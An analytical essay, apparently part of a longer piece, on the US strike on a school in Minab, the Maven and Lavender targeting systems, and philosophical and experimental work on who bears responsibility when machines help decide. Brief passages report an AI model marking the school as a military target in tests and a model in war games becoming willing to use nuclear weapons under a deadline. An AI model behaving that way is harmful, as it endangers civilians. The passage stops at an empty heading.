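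The Pentagon made Maven a permanent, separately funded programme in March 2026. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It would therefore have been involved in the Minab strike whether or not it contributed to the mistake.

In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes with Maven. Staff entered the Minab site, with its outdated description, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

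Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why. Skitka's students also relied on a computer aid to flag problems, and it flagged most of them. Maven, however, may never have been set up to give the warnings that staff at Centcom relied on.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not check the site either. The Biden administration had expanded their work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut several of their teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The officials blamed the missing review on these cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

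If reviewing one target took 30 minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, reviewing 1,000 would take 500 hours. Working 12 hours a day, ten people would need a little over four days and one person about six weeks. After the team shrank to one person, it could have reviewed only a small share of the first day's targets, even if planners had asked it to help.

As a further check, American doctrine lets a commander order "target vetting", in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the opening day of a war. Centcom reportedly did vet targets beforehand, and if the school was one of them, the vetting failed too.

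### Who blames whom

The officials involved in the investigation blamed the compressed schedule, outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and the cuts to civilian protection. They are the best-placed sources, but they spoke anonymously and limited what they disclosed. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had failed at Minab. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that staff who use such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

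That is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven broke down. It is a weaker defence of Palantir's conduct, because some of the company's employees work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If those employees knew that staff were counting on a check the software did not make, they should have corrected the misunderstanding. There is no public evidence that they knew.

Former senior intelligence officials emphasised problems with people and databases more than AI. They described long-standing gaps in how analysts assess targets, and one recalled that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Much of the Minab case fits this explanation. The analyst's remark was lost in 2019, and people later reviewed the building and left the record unchanged. But software makes old records more dangerous because it can turn them into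 a target list in minutes.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the strike on the school and a separate strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission wrote that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding.

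The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* reports that the mission also concluded that American forces had known of a significant risk of hitting a civilian site and had gone ahead recklessly. This goes further than the Bloomberg accounts, in which the warning never reached commanders. Both could be right if commanders knew that many of their records were old but did not know about this building. Whether that amounts to recklessness is a legal question that probably depends on documents the Pentagon has not released.

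The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

### The death toll and the missing report

Published death tolls differ, and some of the reports combine or repeat figures without naming the original source.

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's account of the investigation, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
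| Bloomberg's earlier article on the analyst's remark | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| UN mission, reported by Hindustan Times | More than 150 | No figure reported |
| Fars, an Iranian news agency, cited by Kayhan | 168 | About 120 pupils |
| ARY News | 182 | 168 students |

ARY News counts 168 students and 14 teachers among the dead. Fars gives 168 as the total, so ARY News may have mistaken that for the number of students. Most of the other figures put the number of children killed at about 120 and differ mainly in the number of adults.

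Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's first two phases of damage assessment ended within a week and confirmed American responsibility. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the same CNN story. A third phase, meant to identify the causes, was reportedly never authorised. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out that phase and is also responsible for MIDB, so it would have been examining the failure of its own database.

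Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead a separate, fuller investigation. The general submitted the results in April 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report had still not appeared by the middle of the month.

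### Would a slower process have saved the school?

More time might not have exposed the error. Staff had reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, without such a deadline, and had left the wrong description in place. Repeated reviews add little protection if everyone starts from the same faulty record. The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site.

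Somebody who looked at a recent satellite image would have had a fair chance of noticing the playground. Comparing 1,000 targets with new images for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour day for 17 people. That is little work compared with the rest of the preparations for a war, though getting the images would take extra time. Such a check would probably have saved the school, but the public evidence does not prove it.

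No one has shown that AI chose the school by itself. People had classified the site as military years earlier and entered it into Maven, and several stages of review followed the software's part. The public accounts do not specify what moved the site up to the first day's list. It could have been an algorithm's ranking or a planner's interest in the Guard's navy. Saying that "AI bombed a school" leaves out the people involved in these steps, but AI still played a part because staff trusted Maven and stopped checking.

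Some targeting experts hope that more AI would prevent such errors, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging any conflict for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

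A test by the research company Vals AI is a reason for caution. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, says the company gave AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or list military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of the standard runs, and results varied greatly between different developers' models.

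These were general-purpose models, not Maven, so the 69% does not estimate Maven's error rate. The models were also told to find military targets in a picture that contained a real military compound, which may have led them to mark too much. Asking whether any building looked like a school might have given better results. But an up-to-date image would not have been enough to prevent the error in at least one advanced model.

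### Maven's early use in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. Minab is only one strike out of thousands, so it cannot show whether they are right. Shabibi (2026) tried to test the claim in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

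According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the country to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the third row below is calculated from them by division.

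| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19.

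The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived, by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". That alone could have led to more strikes and more harm in each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not separate those strikes from the rest. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

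The analysis therefore gives no good reason to think that Maven caused the additional deaths, but it does support Shabibi's more modest conclusion that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm. If Maven made strikes safer, only the Pentagon has the records to show it, by comparing similar strikes with and without the software. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that states have a responsibility to know whether they used AI in any of their strikes.

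Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's part is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a man named Barakat, said he and two other farm workers were on their way home in the vehicle. The other two died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

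The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and this detection would have counted as a success in a test of Maven's ability to find vehicles.

### An error rate accepted and a check left unassigned

If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army knew before it approved Lavender for wide use that about one name in ten would be wrong. It did not know which names, but it could have estimated how many from the length of the list. The designers of ACAS X also accepted that their system would cause some collisions, but it makes everybody who boards an aircraft safer. A faster target list does not benefit a man in Gaza who is wrongly marked as a militant, or his children.

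At Minab, nobody seems to have decided that hitting a certain number of schools was acceptable. The analyst had recorded the change, some Centcom staff expected Maven to catch old data, Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility, and nobody asked the civilian-harm team. With so many contributors, each could believe that checking was somebody else's job. That makes it harder to blame any one of them for the deaths, though commanders may still answer for their subordinates under the doctrine of command responsibility.

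The two cases call for different remedies. Having a person check Lavender's names would achieve little if that person only had to confirm that the target was male. The army would have needed to identify militants more reliably, or to stop bombing homes on such weak evidence. At Minab, giving a named officer ten minutes to check a recent photograph of the site might have prevented the mistake.

In both cases, commanders created most of the urgency themselves, unlike the crew of a Patriot battery with a missile apparently coming at it. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant pressure to provide more targets. Washington chose the day of its attack and the number of targets, and the school at Minab had stood behind its own wall for about nine years, so there had been time to identify it.

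Palantir has since built a check similar to one that some Centcom staff thought they already had. It can protect people only if a commander assigns someone to respond to each flag it raises and holds the strike until that person has reviewed the flag.

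## Who is responsible for the outcome

After a death, relatives and courts usually look for someone who did wrong. In the aviation and military cases, many people took part, but few were held accountable.

| Case | Who took part | Who could have prevented the harm | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, the headquarters that approved the shot, the designers of the displays | The captain, the officers who passed on false reports, and the Navy, by putting altitude on the large screens | Nobody received a formal punishment; the US and Iran settled in 1996 |
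| Überlingen, 2002 | Two flight crews, a controller, Skyguide's managers, the people who wrote the TCAS rules | The controller, the managers who left him alone, and the rule-writers, by settling whom pilots should obey | A court convicted four Skyguide employees; civil courts held Germany and two companies liable |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The battery's crew, its trainers, the people who set the missile criteria | The crew, by holding fire, and the Army, by narrowing the criteria or sending the battery's radios with it | The inquiries did not blame the crew |
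| Lavender, from 2023 | Analysts, the commanders who approved the system, its builders | The commanders, by requiring a real check or by not bombing homes | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Minab, 2026 | Analysts, planners, commanders, Palantir, the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams | Anyone with the job of comparing the record with a recent photograph | Nobody so far |

The hospital cases are missing because the evidence about them is statistical and does not concern one death that somebody investigated.

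Only the Überlingen collision led to convictions, even though software was giving the pilots direct orders. The use of machines therefore cannot fully explain why nobody was punished in the other cases. A more obvious difference is that a civilian court tried Skyguide's staff, while in the military cases the armed forces mostly investigated themselves.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers suspect a deeper problem, which is that nobody may deserve the blame for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned it into a case against autonomous weapons. Put together, their argument runs like this:

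1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could know what was likely to happen and could control it.
2. Some machines learn from experience, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. Makers and users are therefore not responsible when such a machine does something unexpected.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.
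6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias argues for the first five steps and Sparrow adds the last two. Matthias illustrates the ordinary rule with a candle. If you burn your house down while using the candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual divides responsibility in the same way, because users who know what a machine will do can control it. But no manual can fully describe a machine that keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, even a more careful programmer could not have prevented every error.

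In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers of this risk, and they could not foresee what the machine would do after learning. The commander sent the aircraft, but the machine chose the target. In Sparrow's view, though, punishment has to make the offender suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would satisfy a victim's family. If a machine could suffer like that, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in building it.

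Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

The sixth step depends on what an army owes its enemies. Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and that an army that cannot tell them treats people like vermin. He accepts that the occasional accident is nobody's fault.

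He also concedes two points that matter for the cases in the table. Existing weapons are still like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray, and requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for some time. But he doubts that approval is enough when a pilot depends on software to label other aircraft as friends or enemies. The Patriot crew, whose display showed a missile symbol, was in almost the same position.

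### Errors that somebody could expect

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. A commander may know roughly how many mistakes a machine will make without being able to predict which ones. Matthias responds in a footnote that a statistic such as 97% reliability is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That seems too quick, because a man who fires into a crowd is plainly responsible for whoever he hits, even though he does not know who it will be.

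The officers who approved Lavender were in a similar position, if Abraham's sources are right about the error rate. They can answer for accepting that rate and for requiring so little checking.

Saying that nobody understands how a system works is a weak excuse. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that using an unpredictable system can itself be negligent if the user can foresee that it may do something dangerous.

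This reply leaves part of the gap open. Suppose that tests of Sparrow's aircraft showed it attacking prisoners once in 10,000 missions, and a commander used it anyway and it killed prisoners. The commander can answer for taking that risk, perhaps recklessly, but did not decide to murder anyone. A human pilot who dropped the bombs would have been a murderer, but here nobody can answer for the decision to kill these particular men. The real disagreement is over whether that matters. It matters little to someone who mainly wants to know who should have prevented the deaths, but a great deal to someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that the dead are owed someone who is responsible for the decision to kill them.

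In the real cases, people made the choices that mattered. Each time, the harm was hard for whoever acted last to foresee, but much easier for someone who had acted earlier. The Patriot crew could not have known that the Tornado's IFF had failed, but the people who set the software's criteria had time to allow for such failures. Skyguide's managers knew about the night staffing, and the Pentagon knew that its target database was unreliable.

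The best candidate for a real gap in responsibility is small. Computers on several ships near the Vincennes were reusing each other's track numbers, which may have led someone to read out the wrong aircraft's speed. Nobody aboard any one ship could see the whole exchange. But even here, no machine had learned anything, and engineers had designed the numbering system.

Language models come closer to the case Matthias described. Before Payne ran his war games, a planner might not have known that a deadline in the scenario could make GPT-5.2 willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A planner who has the results can no longer claim ignorance, and one who relies on a model without ever testing it has chosen not to find out how it behaves.

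### A vote that most members reject

Gaps of this kind can also appear in groups that use no machines. Suppose that three officers must approve air strikes, and that their rule is to strike only if a building is military and has no civilians inside. Here are their honest opinions about one building:

| Officer | Is it military? | Is it free of civilians? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
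| Brook | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on the strike itself, they reject it by two to one. If they instead vote on the two questions and then apply their rule, each question passes by two to one and the strike is approved, although only Adams thinks they should strike. Of the 16 combinations of answers that would approve a strike under the second procedure, six have only one officer in favour.

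Suppose the building turns out to be full of people. Adams made an honest mistake. Brook was right about the civilians but was outvoted. Costa was wrong about the civilians but would have spared the building anyway. Each answered the questions as well as they could, yet together they approved an attack that two of them opposed.

Voting on each question separately gives the group reasons that fit its decision and that others can check later. If the officers vote only on the strike, their decision contradicts what most of them believe about the building. Software makes separate votes more likely because it can collect each officer's answers on a form and apply the rule itself, without anyone having to ask whether the officers want the result. The person who designed the form could have added a final question asking this, and would be the right person to question first about the deaths.

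### Can an organisation be responsible?

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts from cases where the blame that individuals deserve falls short of the harm. He calls the shortfall a responsibility gap or "responsibility void". One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

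List argues that some organisations can be responsible in their own right, over and above their members, a view he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. He writes that it would be wishful thinking to infer that a company must be responsible just because we would like somebody to be. If a crowd stampedes in a freak accident and no one did anything wrong, no one is to blame, and the crowd can't take the blame instead because it is not an agent.

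An organisation can be responsible for an outcome only if it meets three conditions. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements. It must have the information it needs to do so, or reasonable access to it. And it must control what it chooses. A hospital or an army can plausibly meet all three, because it has goals, collects information and has procedures for deciding what to do.

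The condition about information is especially useful for Minab. Because an analyst had recorded the changes to the building, the Pentagon had reasonable access to a fact that its commanders reportedly lacked. It can be responsible for failing to connect its own records even if no single officer was to blame for not knowing.

Awkwardly, List's first condition implies that an organisation becomes less fit to bear responsibility when it gets rid of people who help it make moral judgements. The teams that Hegseth cut, for example, were part of how the Pentagon judged whether its strikes were right. The sensible reply is that the Pentagon was fit to bear responsibility when it made the cuts, and has to answer for them.

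The main objection to blaming organisations is that it lets individuals avoid responsibility. A court cannot imprison a hospital, and a fine may leave less money for its patients. Investigators who can blame "the company" may also stop looking for the managers who ran it badly, although in the Skyguide case a court did convict individuals. List does not want the company's responsibility to replace that of its members, but in practice the search for responsible individuals may end once the organisation settles.

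List (2021) applies the same reasoning to machines in a later paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and AI systems are both nonhuman agents, so if a company can be responsible in principle, an AI system might be too. He recommends that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, somebody has agreed to take over the liability, or both. For now, a hospital could write only the second condition into a contract. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects that the first condition is too demanding, because moral machines are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check quality. He also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills a gap in responsibility only if we already have good reasons to hold the group that signs it responsible.

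### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Commanders already answer for soldiers they do not fully control, so some philosophers and lawyers want them to answer for machines in the same way. Oimann and Salatino (2025) examine this proposal. Under the international law of command responsibility, a court can convict commanders of failing to act if they had actual control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

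The doctrine of command responsibility seems to fit Lavender in some respects, since the commanders controlled the system's use, reportedly knew its error rate and could have required longer checks. But the doctrine presupposes a crime by a subordinate, and a program has no criminal intent and cannot be punished. Lawyers could replace the duty to punish with a duty to repair or withdraw the machine, but that would be a new law. It may be simpler to charge commanders with their own recklessness, which doesn't require treating the software as a subordinate.

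In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues more broadly that any responsibility gap results from an institution's choices, not from the technology. If a machine acts too fast for its operators to intervene, responsibility moves to whoever defined its targets and limits beforehand. Filler's model is the US Navy, where a captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision can still lose her command.

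The Vincennes is a hard case for anyone who relies on that tradition. Captain Rogers himself gave the order to fire, yet he later received a medal for his time in command. The medal was consistent with the Navy's rule, since Fogarty had found no negligence. But it shows how much the rule depends on the superiors who decide what counts as negligence, and who may have bought the equipment or written the orders themselves.

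### Developers and the people in between

Another answer is to spread responsibility over everyone who shaped the decision, including people far from the battlefield. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) think that the usual accounts of who might be responsible leave out an important group, the integrators, who fit a new system into an organisation's existing work. Integrators tell developers what users need and teach users what the system's output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to speak of "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators.

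In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for the same place, which helped American codebreakers work out that it was going to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues give this as an example of a failure of integration, because better training would have taught the users to vary their codewords.

The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the idea also applies to the misunderstanding at Centcom about what Maven checked. Telling the staff what the software did not check would have been an integrator's job. The public accounts do not establish who had that job, or whether anyone did.

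People can share responsibility for an outcome without each becoming less responsible. If ten people each knew about a danger and could each have removed it alone, the presence of the other nine excuses none of them. The usual objection, that responsibility shared among hundreds of people shrinks to nothing, is stronger when each person's contribution was small and looked harmless at the time. An analyst who records a change in the wrong tool has done very little wrong, and a hundred such lapses do not add up to one serious offence.

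### Agreeing in advance, or living with the gap

An organisation could instead choose the responsible person before anything goes wrong, so that the relatives of anyone killed would at least know who that person is. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility for what an autonomous machine may do in return for the prestige of a high office.

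Such a promise can fairly create a duty to pay, explain or resign, but whether it can create guilt is less clear. If I promise to answer for whatever my neighbour does and he robs a bank, I may owe the bank its money without being guilty of robbery. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can become responsible for harm from AI just by declaring that they are. Sparrow's complaint also applies here, because an officer might go to prison for something he could not control. He agreed to it, but a promise that comes with promotion may be hard to refuse, and a general could pass the responsibility down to a major.

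In a 2022 paper, the philosopher John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome what he calls techno-responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice, and being responsible for it can harm her for years. If a machine makes the choice and nobody is responsible, that may be a benefit. Societies already accept something similar for accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias notes that they spread the costs through taxes and insurance.

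Danaher's argument is most persuasive when the options are equally bad and the people affected have accepted the procedure, as patients might accept a lottery. It is much less persuasive when a better option existed, as at Minab, where a recent photograph would probably have prevented the deaths. Filler would reject the argument even for tragic choices, because he thinks a commander should go on feeling the moral weight of a justified killing. The relief Danaher describes also goes to the decision-maker, while the victims' families no longer have a person to ask for an explanation.

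### The crumple zone and the recording

Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She uses the term for cases where a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the machine's reputation.

Filler is more hopeful about machines. People under stress have always made decisions that are hard to reconstruct afterwards, whereas a computer can record what information it had and which options it rejected. In Filler's view, this record supplies the evidence against a commander rather than excusing him.

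Both of them have a point, as the Vincennes case shows. The ship's recordings corrected the false report that the plane was diving. But they also drew blame toward the operators and away from Aegis, because they covered seven minutes in the combat centre and none of the meetings where somebody decided to leave altitude off the large screens. Logs that start only when an emergency begins will nearly always implicate the people who responded to it.

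After the Überlingen mid-air collision, evidence from the flight recorders implicated a controller and a crew, but investigators also examined the management behind them. Recordings therefore need not leave operators with the blame for a wider failure, if somebody also examines the decisions that came before it. For hospital software, that would mean recording who chose the alert threshold, what error rates they had seen and how many nurses they expected to answer the alerts.

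Someone outside the organisation must also be able to read the record, but the Pentagon has not released its report on Minab. Filler also warns that AI can become a "moral car wash" for leaders, who claim they lacked knowledge or control while accountability falls on people below them.

### Whom people blame

Elish's idea also predicts that people will blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested a similar prediction in four online experiments. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants then rated the person's responsibility on a slider from 0 (none) to 100 (all).

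| Participants | Mistake | Who judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discrimination | The team member | 48 | 41 |
| 602 | Falsified finances | An observer | About 65 | 51 |
| | Wrong file numbers | An observer | 65 | 54 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | The team member | 59 | 48 |
| 601 | Discrimination | An observer | 64 | 55 |
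| | Discrimination | The team member | 56 | 45 |

People put more responsibility on the human in every comparison, even when they imagined themselves in that role. The differences ranged from small to moderately large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). In the experiment with 602 people, about 44% of the effect was statistically linked to the belief that the AI had less freedom to decide than a human colleague would.

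In the first row, people with an AI teammate gave themselves an average of 48 out of 100 points of responsibility, but their answers were more spread out than with a human colleague. This suggests that some people took nearly all the blame and others hardly any. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, and all four experiments were about an imaginary bank, with no time pressure.

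Commanders may attract blame in a similar way. Oimann and Salatino describe an experiment by Kneer and Christen, who gave Japanese, German and American participants a version of Sparrow's war crime scenario. The Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible for sending an autonomous weapon than for sending a human pilot, and the Japanese held him equally responsible in both cases. But participants in all three countries blamed the commander who sent the machine less than they blamed a human pilot who committed the crime. Some of the blame that a pilot would have received went to no one, or to the machine, which many participants were willing to blame.

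### Who feels responsible

How responsible people feel is a separate matter. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

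Participants with only one action left felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no detectable difference. Based on the published test statistic, the number of available actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, which is a large effect. Participants with one action could still refuse it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, and refusing did not save the drone.

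People given only one option also made better decisions than those given more, since the AI in this study always left the right action available until the final round. People with two options did not do detectably better than people with six. So in this experiment, supervisors became more accurate only when they had no real choice, which was also when they stopped feeling responsible.

The findings about the AI's responsibility are less clear. The study's summary reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI, but the detailed results show a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so participants did not shift the responsibility they no longer felt onto the developer.

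Together, the bank and drone experiments suggest how an unfair arrangement could arise. Observers may blame a supervisor because she was the only human present, while she feels, with some justification, that she had no say. No one has yet measured both observers' blame and the supervisor's sense of control in the same emergency.

Military hierarchies may weaken the feeling further. Oimann and Salatino report research by Caspar and colleagues in which both the person who gave an order and the person who carried it out had a reduced sense of having caused the result. The researchers measured this indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People judge that interval to be shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. If commanders and soldiers both feel less responsible, each may leave it to the other to worry about the outcome.

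These findings do not settle who is responsible. Blaming the software did not reduce the harm to the bank's customers, and a commander who feels nothing may still be guilty. The fact that participants blamed a robot does not show that robots can deserve blame. The drone supervisors' feelings happen to agree with the control condition for responsibility, since people with a single useless option could not have saved the drone. The bank story had no right answer to compare responses with, because the researchers left out the facts needed to determine one.

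### Doctors who follow or overrule the machine

American juries often decide whether a doctor's treatment was negligent, which depends roughly on whether the doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to make that judgement. In their scenarios, an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

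When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. A cautious doctor might conclude that accepting a recommendation for standard treatment is the safest choice for the doctor, even with an atypical patient whom the treatment will harm.

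In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. In one of the two scenarios, a missed bleed in the brain, jurors were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI's warnings were false.

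Any fair judgement of a missed alert must take the false alerts into account. Jurors will find it hard to understand how a nurse in Michigan could ignore the one true sepsis alert unless they also hear about the 34 false ones, which give them a reason to ask who was responsible for sending them all to the ward.

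## When handing over the decision can be justified

Whether anyone should let a machine decide is a separate question from who will answer for its mistakes. The usual reason for letting it decide is that fewer people will die.

### The argument from better outcomes

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that letting machines make lethal decisions in war can be justified. French and Lindsay (2022) summarise his argument in order to oppose it in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*. Soldiers get frightened and angry, and in surveys some admit to caring little about the laws of war. A robot feels no fear or anger. Arkin also points out that it has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has better evidence about the target.

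French and Lindsay themselves describe an incident that fits his argument. In November 2005, after a bomb killed one of their own, American marines in Haditha, Iraq, killed 24 unarmed civilians. Two researchers who studied one minute of that day concluded that the marines' emotional state had kept them from noticing important signs, including that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons. A sensor could have measured the car's height regardless of the bombing.

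In medicine, the argument for handing over the decision is more about skill than temper. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The experts were mostly not in a hurry. In an emergency, the formula's advantage could grow because haste doesn't affect its calculations. It could also disappear if the formula needs a blood test result that isn't back yet. The trial of public defibrillators is better evidence for urgent decisions because it counted survivors.

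Arkin had no such trial to draw on. He compared real soldiers with robots that no army had yet fielded, so his comparison left out any mistakes he had not foreseen the robots making. But if a machine does make fewer fatal errors than people can in the same time, insisting on a human decision leads to more deaths, and someone owes the relatives an explanation for those deaths too.

### Seventy per cent against eighty-five

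The argument depends heavily on how much harm each minute of delay does. In an invented example, a group makes the right decision 90% of the time if it has ten minutes to think. Each minute of delay lowers the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points, because a patient is bleeding or a missile is approaching. A machine is right 85% of the time and answers immediately. The group can also let the machine decide and spend two minutes checking its answer.

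| Who decides | Right decision | Lost to delay | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group alone | 90% | 20 points | 70% |
| The machine alone | 85% | None | 85% |
| The machine, with a check that catches half its errors | 92.5% | 4 points | 88.5% |
| The machine, with a check that catches a tenth of its errors | 86.5% | 4 points | 82.5% |

The group's judgment is better than the machine's, but its results are worse. In this case, adding a human check helps only if it catches more than about 27% of the machine's errors, enough to make up for the two-minute delay.

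The table also leaves out correct decisions that checkers would reverse, so it overstates the benefit of checking. If the checkers who catch half of the errors also reverse one correct decision in 20, the result falls by another 4.25 points, to 84.25%, which is slightly worse than having no check.

If each minute of delay lowers the score by less than half a percentage point, the group does better than the unchecked machine. At exactly half a point per minute, they tie at 85%.

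### The same mistake a thousand times

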